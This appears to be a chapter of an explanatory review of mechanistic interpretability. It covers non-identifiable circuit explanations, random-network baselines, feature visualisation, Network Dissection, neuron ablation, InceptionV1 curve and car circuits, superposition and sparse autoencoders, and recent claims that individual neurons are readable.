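Several incompatible accounts of the same network can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call such explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics meaning that the evidence does not single one out. To find out how common this problem is, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible accounts.

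One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining subset, called a circuit, as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly.

For each circuit, they then worked out which logic gates, such as AND or OR, its neurons could be computing. A circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activity on average, and there were about 45,500 across all circuits. They also searched the network for groups of neurons that matched the steps of either of two XOR algorithms in every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

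The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

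These counts are partly a result of easy tests. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, and a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers alone, regardless of what the removed neurons did in the full network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a simple example how a better test can help. Two units, left and right, copy the same on-or-off input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone gives the correct output. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help.

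Now suppose we force the left unit on while the input is off. The output comes on, but an account that includes only the right unit predicts that it will stay off. Forcing the right unit on rules out the account that includes only the left unit in the same way, so only the account with both units remains. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network with many redundant paths is an unsolved problem.

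### Convincing results from untrained networks

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activity and looks for an algorithm's variables in the result. A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task.

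The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It recovers the input from the activity, calculates what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supplies activity that makes the network produce that answer. Because the mapping can produce the match this way, the match doesn't show how the network solves the task.

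Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They gave language models of different sizes sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks the order of the names and picks one accordingly. With a flexible mapping, the interchange accuracy was 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a rotation, the accuracy followed the model's progress during training much more closely. The flexible mapping did badly on test sentences containing names that had not been used to find it, which suggests that it had partly memorised its examples.

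Simpler methods can also produce findings in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper lists similar results for neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few candidate features, have found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights, and heat maps of image classifiers with random weights have shown the outlines of objects.

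In the paper's own experiment, the researchers used probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the activity of a language model called BERT. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the trained model's results were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

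Random layers do well because they pass on much of the information in their input. The word "awful" suggests a bad review before any layer has processed it. The comparison can also support a finding, as it did in a third experiment on another language model. Probes predicted the locations of places from their names, and those using only the input representations explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing these representations through random layers lowered the figure to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training had therefore improved how the model represented location, although a probe cannot show whether the model uses this information.

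### Choosing between rival accounts

Allowing only rotations, or other linear mappings, avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified. This restriction is reasonable if networks store features as directions in a layer's activity, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. But there is evidence that networks store some features in other ways, and a linear mapping could miss them. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to believe the hypothesis. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so. Testing the mapping on new material, such as unfamiliar names, is a useful check in either case.

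Preferring simpler explanations also helps only up to a point. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron.

A more direct approach is to test an account against specific rivals. One rival is that the method would have found something similar in any network. To test this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends applying the same method to B randomised networks and calculating

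$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 randomised networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This rules out findings that depend only on the network's design and inputs. It can't show which of two accounts is correct when both fit the trained network. That requires an input or intervention for which their predictions differ, like the source (4, 5, 7) in the addition example. A mathematical proof that covers all inputs would be stronger still.

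*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides statistical tests for circuits in language models, including one for unnecessary connections. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from two circuits described in earlier research hardly affected how well they reproduced the full model's behaviour, so the original accounts had included connections that contributed little.

Some researchers accept that several accounts may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should report all the accounts that pass their tests, instead of picking one arbitrarily. Anyone who believes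 that a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the other accounts.

Two accounts of a network can be equally good for one purpose but not for another. We can describe network B as adding its two hidden values or as taking the larger of the two. Both descriptions give the same output for every picture, so either will do for predicting decisions. But if an engineer sets both values to 0.3, adding them gives 0.6 and "yes", while taking the larger gives 0.3 and "no". Anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know that it adds them.

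## What do filters compute, and can it be read from their weights?

A mechanistic explanation has to state what each part of a network represents and how the weights build it from earlier parts. In the first layer we can read both from the weights, because each weight multiplies a pixel, as in the 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges. In later layers the weights multiply the outputs of many channels, so we can't interpret them without knowing what those channels respond to. Olah therefore divides the work into two steps in the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, first understanding the neurons and then the weights between them. "Neuron" here means a filter together with its feature map.

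### Pictures that excite a neuron

The quickest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that give the neuron its highest values. These photographs often look alike, but they may share several features, and the neuron may respond to only one of them. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, that responds to curves, though its top photographs include many clocks. A neuron whose top photographs all show dogs' heads might likewise respond to the whole head, to the snout, or to a kind of fur found only on heads.

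Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead of searching for one. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan, which set the goal of finding

$$x^* = \arg\max_{|x| = \rho} h(x),$$

the picture x of fixed length ρ for which the neuron's value h(x) is highest. For a first-layer filter with weights w, the answer is $x^* = \rho\, w/|w|$, which is simply a picture of the weights. For deeper neurons, a computer starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's value, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The calculation is the same gradient that a simple heat map displays, but for a neuron instead of a class, and followed for many steps. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan's pictures showed lines and curves for early neurons and entire digits for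 late ones.

Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the neuron's value, so a clock face is less likely to appear by association. But the picture shows only a peak in that value. Suppose the neurons are the outputs of the two-pixel networks A and B, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.6) ends at (1, 1) for both, although B's value is just as high for the blank picture. A second search from (0.3, 0.3) would find B's other peak, which is why researchers usually make several pictures per neuron. The search also needs extra constraints to produce a recognisable picture, and these may affect how faithful it is.

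Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested what people learn from the pictures. They took photographs that strongly excited an InceptionV1 neuron and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy the square lowered the neuron's value as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants studied nine reference images for the neuron and then chose the copy they thought excited it more. Each kind of reference had 50 online participants, and two of the researchers also took the test. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

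| Reference images | Online participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs with the highest values | 67 | 73 |
| A mixture of both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent. The visualisations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. A participant who ignored the references and always chose the copy with the main object less covered would have scored 63 per cent. The experiment used squares of only one size, and the results varied widely between neurons. Participants found a neuron that seemed to respond to yellow and black easy, but did little better than chance on many others. They also had only the pictures, whereas a researcher can draw new test images and inspect the weights.

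### Matching neurons with labelled concepts

Network Dissection names neurons with a score instead of a person's judgement. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and ski resorts. For each neuron, they marked the positions where its value was in the top 1 per cent across all positions in all the images. A second network, trained to outline things in photographs, marked the positions that showed each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union,

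$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{share of positions with both marks}}{\text{share of positions with at least one mark}}.$$

Suppose a neuron's marks cover 1 per cent of all positions, aeroplanes cover 2 per cent, and the overlap is 0.25 per cent. The score is 0.25/(1 + 2 − 0.25), or about 9 per cent. One real neuron scored 9.0 per cent for aeroplanes, although the training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but never "aeroplane". A threshold on this neuron's highest value also separated airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer.

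Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that a network's individual neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them that carry the same information.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of neurons score above 4 per cent for any concept. The scores are low partly because the scoring rule always marks about 1 per cent of positions for each neuron. If a concept covers 10 per cent of positions, even a neuron that responds only to that concept can score at most 10 per cent. No neuron can reach 4 per cent for a concept that covers more than a quarter of positions, as walls or sky might.

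The method also finds only concepts that are on its list. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) says the researchers would not have expected to find this feature, and a list of everyday objects and materials would not include it.

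A more serious objection in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* is that a match between a neuron and a concept doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for that concept. The aeroplane neuron could score 9 per cent without affecting any label.

### Switching neurons off

To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers can fix its output at zero and measure the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this test to ask whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

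$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average value for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

A neuron's class selectivity hardly predicted how much harm removing it did. The correlation was 0.095 on handwritten digits and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where more selective neurons mattered less, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. That goes further than the measurement, because a neuron can respond to an easily named feature without being selective for a class. Curves, for example, appear in pictures of almost every class, so a neuron that responds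 to them would have a class selectivity close to zero. Morcos and colleagues noted in the original paper that they had not tested selectivity for features.

They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a neuron that responded to beds from a scene classifier. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Measured by the worst-hit class, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing others. The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, but removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that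 class by about 28 points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

To guard against chance results, Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons using training photographs, then used other photographs to measure how much accuracy fell when neurons were removed. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes, and how well it classified all 365 scene types, with various neurons removed from the last convolutional layer.

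| Neurons left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance: 50) | All scenes (chance: 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. So each class depends on a small group of neurons in this layer, and the group differs from class to class.

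*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* finds such evidence unconvincing because removing neurons reduced a class's performance by only about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. The ski-resort experiment suggests that losses can be small because several neurons can support the same class, and the rest remain when one is removed.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a neuron shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn a selective neuron. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports, from training networks with a penalty on selectivity, that networks do not need it and sometimes perform worse with it. These findings are a good reason not to assume that every network has a neuron for beds, but they matter less for explaining a particular network that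 does have one.

Removing neurons from a classifier shows which classes depend on them, but only indirectly tests whether they are named correctly. A "snow" neuron could still be responding to any bright, even surface. The test is more direct in a network that generates pictures, because the effect is visible. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" neurons from a network that generates pictures of churches, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the pictures showed the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

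### From edges to curves

None of these experiments shows how a neuron comes to respond to snow or beds. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the answer in InceptionV1's weights. Before the ReLU, the value of neuron j at position p is

$$a_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, h_i(p + d),$$

where $h_i(p+d)$ is the value of an earlier neuron i at a distance and direction d from p, and $W_{ij}(d)$ is the weight for that neuron and offset. The weights that connect any two neurons therefore form a small grid, often 5 by 5, which researchers can draw as a picture. Once they know what neuron i responds to, the grid shows where that feature raises or lowers neuron j's value. In parts of InceptionV1, the connection consists of two steps with a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored that ReLU, so those grids are approximations.

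Their most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover nearly all orientations. The first layer detects edges, and later layers combine these into lines and short curves, then into longer curves. In the grid of weights connecting a short-curve neuron to a long-curve neuron of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. When short curves in an image follow one another along this path, they all fall on positive weights and their values add up, but when they are scattered, most of them miss the positive weights. The weights from neurons that detect short curves bending the opposite way are negative all along the path.

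Researchers can use the weights to predict how a neuron will behave, and Cammarata and colleagues checked this prediction in several ways. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's values, and the patches labelled as curves had clearly higher values than the rest. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the value of one neuron gradually fell while that of the next in the family rose. Simple drawings of curves produced values up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers made the corners rounder.

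Some of the behaviour remains unexplained. The neuron that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely is active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and clear or imperfect curves account for only about 55 per cent of its total activity. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the human labeller missed. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the response by several standard deviations. Short lines at right angles to the curve also excite these neurons; there are several possible explanations, but none is preferred. Neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill gaps in the family's range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found that some neurons nobody could interpret also help to represent interpretable features.

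### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without copying the learned weights. Olah describes a small Python program that did this by filling in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the neurons in a family are mostly rotated copies of one another, so a programmer can write the grid of weights for one orientation and rotate it to get the rest.

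*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the learned and hand-written neurons on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. The hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones across the whole range. This is strong evidence that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, and few explanations of a network have passed such a demanding test. It doesn't prove that the learned neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the real circuit has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and the hand-written version handled changes in colour and texture less well.

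Drawn curves also test only the detectors. To measure how much the missing details matter for classification, one has to replace the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and count how many photographs the network still labels correctly.

### Wheels below, windows above

The same way of reading weights works for some neurons that respond to objects. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Its largest inputs come from neurons for windows and neurons for wheels. The weights from the window neurons are positive in the upper part of the grid, and those from the wheel neurons are positive in the lower part.

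Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight for windows is +1 in the upper half and −1 in the lower half, the weights for wheels are the reverse, and the bias is −1. The car photograph has window = 2 in the upper half and wheel = 3 in the lower half, so the neuron's value is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If we turn the photograph upside down, the sum is −2 − 3 − 1 = −6, and the ReLU makes it 0. If the photograph had the windows in the upper half but no wheels, the value would be 2 − 1 = 1.

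A second neuron has weights of +1 for windows and wheels everywhere. Its value for the upright car is also 4, and a heat map that divides the value among the features would be identical for the two neurons. But the second neuron also has a value of 4 for the upside-down car and for a heap of wheels and windows in a scrapyard. An experimenter could discover the difference by rotating the photograph, but only after thinking of that test. The first neuron's weights show in advance that its value depends on the arrangement, and they explain why one arrangement excites it and another doesn't.

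InceptionV1 has a circuit for dogs' heads that spans four layers. In the first three, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. Each set has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the fourth layer, a neuron receives positive weights from both sets and so responds to a head facing either way. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, and the fourth layer lines up the two cases so that the snout ends up in the same place.

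In a simplified version, let L and R be the values for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two sets compute ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), and the final neuron adds them. The result is 3 if one value is 3 and the other is 0, but 0 if both are 3. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit partly behaves this way, responding to either orientation but not both. The network could have learned something much cruder, such as responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

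Editing the network tests this account. Olah reports that removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Predicting this error is more specific than predicting that accuracy will fall, and the result links the circuit to the network's labels, though the talk gives no figures.

### Between the car neuron and the label

The car neuron responds to windows above wheels, so it could have a high value for convertibles, sports cars and minivans, which are separate classes in ImageNet. The logits that decide between them depend on the layers that follow, where the circuit is harder to trace. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several polysemantic neurons, most of which seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Coverage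 was best in the early layers, at about 80 per cent.

Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole network, but they hope that, with enough effort, researchers can break the broader claims down into claims about circuits. It would help if different networks learned the same circuits, because researchers would not have to start over with each new network. The group found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, but called this evidence anecdotal.

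The amount of work is a problem even for one network. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons and spent months. They argue that this needn't be discouraging, because a feature visualisation and a few top photographs usually reveal the basics of a neuron in seconds. But when Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants the same kinds of picture, accuracy rose only from 60 to 67 per cent. The evidence for the curve detectors is much stronger because it also includes drawn stimuli, weights and a working copy. Most of the other 3,000 neurons have not been studied as closely.

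## Are single neurons the right parts for an explanation?

Researchers could rarely interpret the weights in the late layers of InceptionV1, because they did not know what most of the neurons respond to. Some of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known is neuron 55 in layer 4e, which has high values for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When a later neuron has a positive weight from this one, we can't tell from the weight alone whether it brings in evidence of cats or of cars.

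### Three features in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. In the version of superposition that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across the neurons, and the directions overlap because there are more features than neurons.

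Suppose a layer has two neurons, with no ReLU, and has to store three features: cat face, car front and tree. The directions can lie 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{car}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \quad d_{\text{tree}} = (-1,\ 0).$$

A picture of a cat face sets the first neuron to 0.5 and the second to 0.87. If a picture contains several features, each neuron adds their values. To check for a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two values by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. For a cat alone, the sum for the cat feature is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The sum for the car feature is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0.

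| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 behaves like the puzzling neuron in InceptionV1, with the same value for a cat as for a car. Distinguishing them requires both neurons. The last two rows show interference between features that appear together. When a cat and a car appear together, each feature's reading is halved, and when all three features appear together, they cancel out completely. This matters little if the features are rare. If each appears independently in one picture in 100, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000.

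If late layers work like this, a neuron is the wrong unit to study, because which features share it is an accident of how their directions fit together. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the two-unit network whose activity had to be rotated by 20 degrees, both units mixed both inputs, even though the network had as many units as features and the features did not overlap.

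### Looking for the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find the directions. It takes a layer's activity $h$ and computes a value $f_i$, zero or above, for each item on a list of candidate features that is usually much longer than the list of neurons. It then rebuilds the activity by adding up the items' directions $d_i$, each of length 1, in those amounts. Training minimises

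$$\Big|h - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few items at a time, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the two-neuron layer, if the list contains the cat direction, the autoencoder can rebuild the activity for a cat with a single value of 1, at a penalty of λ. If the list contains only the neurons' own axes, the autoencoder needs values of 0.5 and 0.87, at a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the cat direction, even though it uses no labels for cats.

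The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small. With only the cat item active, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the item settles at 0.9 and the reconstruction misses a tenth of the activity. The penalty can also merge features. If cats often sat on cars in the training pictures, one item along (1, 0) would add λ to the loss, while separate items for cat and car would add 2λ, so the autoencoder might list "cat on a car" as a feature. The list of features therefore depends on the penalty and the choice of pictures as well as the network.

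Sparse autoencoders have had some success with vision models. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied them to the model's early layers. They found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the range covered by single neurons, and separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

Other methods also find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each direction by the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most. Directions from k-means, which groups activity into clusters and gives one direction per cluster, scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural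 Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most.

These results are stronger evidence against neurons than for superposition. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, but a layer has no more principal components than neurons, and Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage with exactly 256 clusters. Their score agreed well with people's judgements only in early layers, and the cat-and-car neuron is in a much later layer.

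The lists of features that sparse autoencoders produce have several known faults, which Barez and colleagues catalogue. Some features are never active, and some duplicate others. Features split as the list gets longer, so one feature for dogs becomes several for different breeds, and no length is clearly the right one. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so the dog feature may stay at zero for poodles because the poodle feature already covers them.

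Training the autoencoder again from a different random seed can also produce a different list of directions. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues found that this instability was severe in vision models. They reduced it by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of the network's activity on real pictures. If two lists fit a network's activity equally well, it is hard to argue that either one contains the network's own parts.

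The autoencoder also fails to rebuild some of the activity. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activity in a language model with the best reconstruction then available. The model usually predicted the next word only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires such replacements in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

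Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether directions correspond to features at all. Hewitt added a single vector at four strengths in a language model, and each strength steered the output towards a different task. If a direction stood for one feature, a greater strength should have produced more of that feature, not a different task.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models in 2023 and found that neurons were no easier to read in models that were larger or trained on more data, even though larger networks have more neurons and so might need less overlap. None of the newer models was easier to read than InceptionV1. To test this, they showed participants the nine pictures that excited a neuron most and the nine that excited it least, then asked which of two new pictures would also excite it strongly.

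### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original InceptionV1 circuits work, argued that the group had misread its own examples. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes that a network's neurons are its readable parts after all. According to Cammarata, superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Its late layers were messy because of flaws in the architecture, and weak tools made them look messier. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

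Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also excite the neuron, while round things lower its value. Feature visualisation had hidden this because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so searching for an image that gives the neuron its highest possible value tends to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's group kept the search to images that excite the neuron much as real photographs do, and also looked for the images that lowered its value most.

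The new account makes predictions that the old label "cats and cars" did not. The neuron should respond to a plain drawing of a V, but not to a cat or car photographed so that no V is visible. Drawings like these provided much of the evidence for the curve detectors. Without them, "V shape" is a loose description that could fit many photographs.

The second example is the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The original researchers, Cammarata among them, thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. 高 reports that tracing and ablation experiments showed the "dog" neurons responding to things that face the camera and look symmetrical. Dogs dominated their visualisations because the training set has far more dogs than cars. The neurons pass information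 about the pose to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit that seemed to show superposition in this way, and knows of no other published one.

Cammarata also modernised InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata judges that 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new network's last layer are. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

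This is hard to reconcile with the finding that newer vision models were no easier to read than InceptionV1. The results may differ because Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had only pictures to work from. The standard for calling a neuron readable may also differ, since a researcher who has studied a neuron closely can find it readable when a newcomer can't predict its response. Giving newcomers the new descriptions and asking them to choose between unseen pictures would help separate these possibilities.

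In another experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader role. One responded to curves and rings, covering the work of ten separate curve detectors. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, the ten neurons should have been incoherent.

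The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Overlap causes little interference only when features rarely occur together, and curves occur in nearly every photograph, often several at a time, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect overlap in an early layer. The small networks with one neuron for many kinds of car are a better test, because particular kinds of car are rare.

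### How a neuron might acquire several roles

Cammarata proposes that one neuron comes to respond to very different things through recursive generalisation, not because the network packs features arbitrarily. The neuron starts with one role, branches out to related ones, and then branches out again from those. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

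The danger is that a long enough chain can connect almost anything. One example in 高's report goes from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. The order of events in training separates an explanation from a story made up afterwards, since each branch should appear after the one it grew from. Cammarata followed neurons through training, including the least readable ones in the original InceptionV1 architecture, and reports that they spread into neighbouring territory.

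Most of the new evidence comes from language models, where early results for neurons were discouraging. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study in which the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year that could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two poles. About 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats the 90 per cent figure as only a rough indication.

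In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values guessed from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This second test is harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each word, but it covered only strong responses. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

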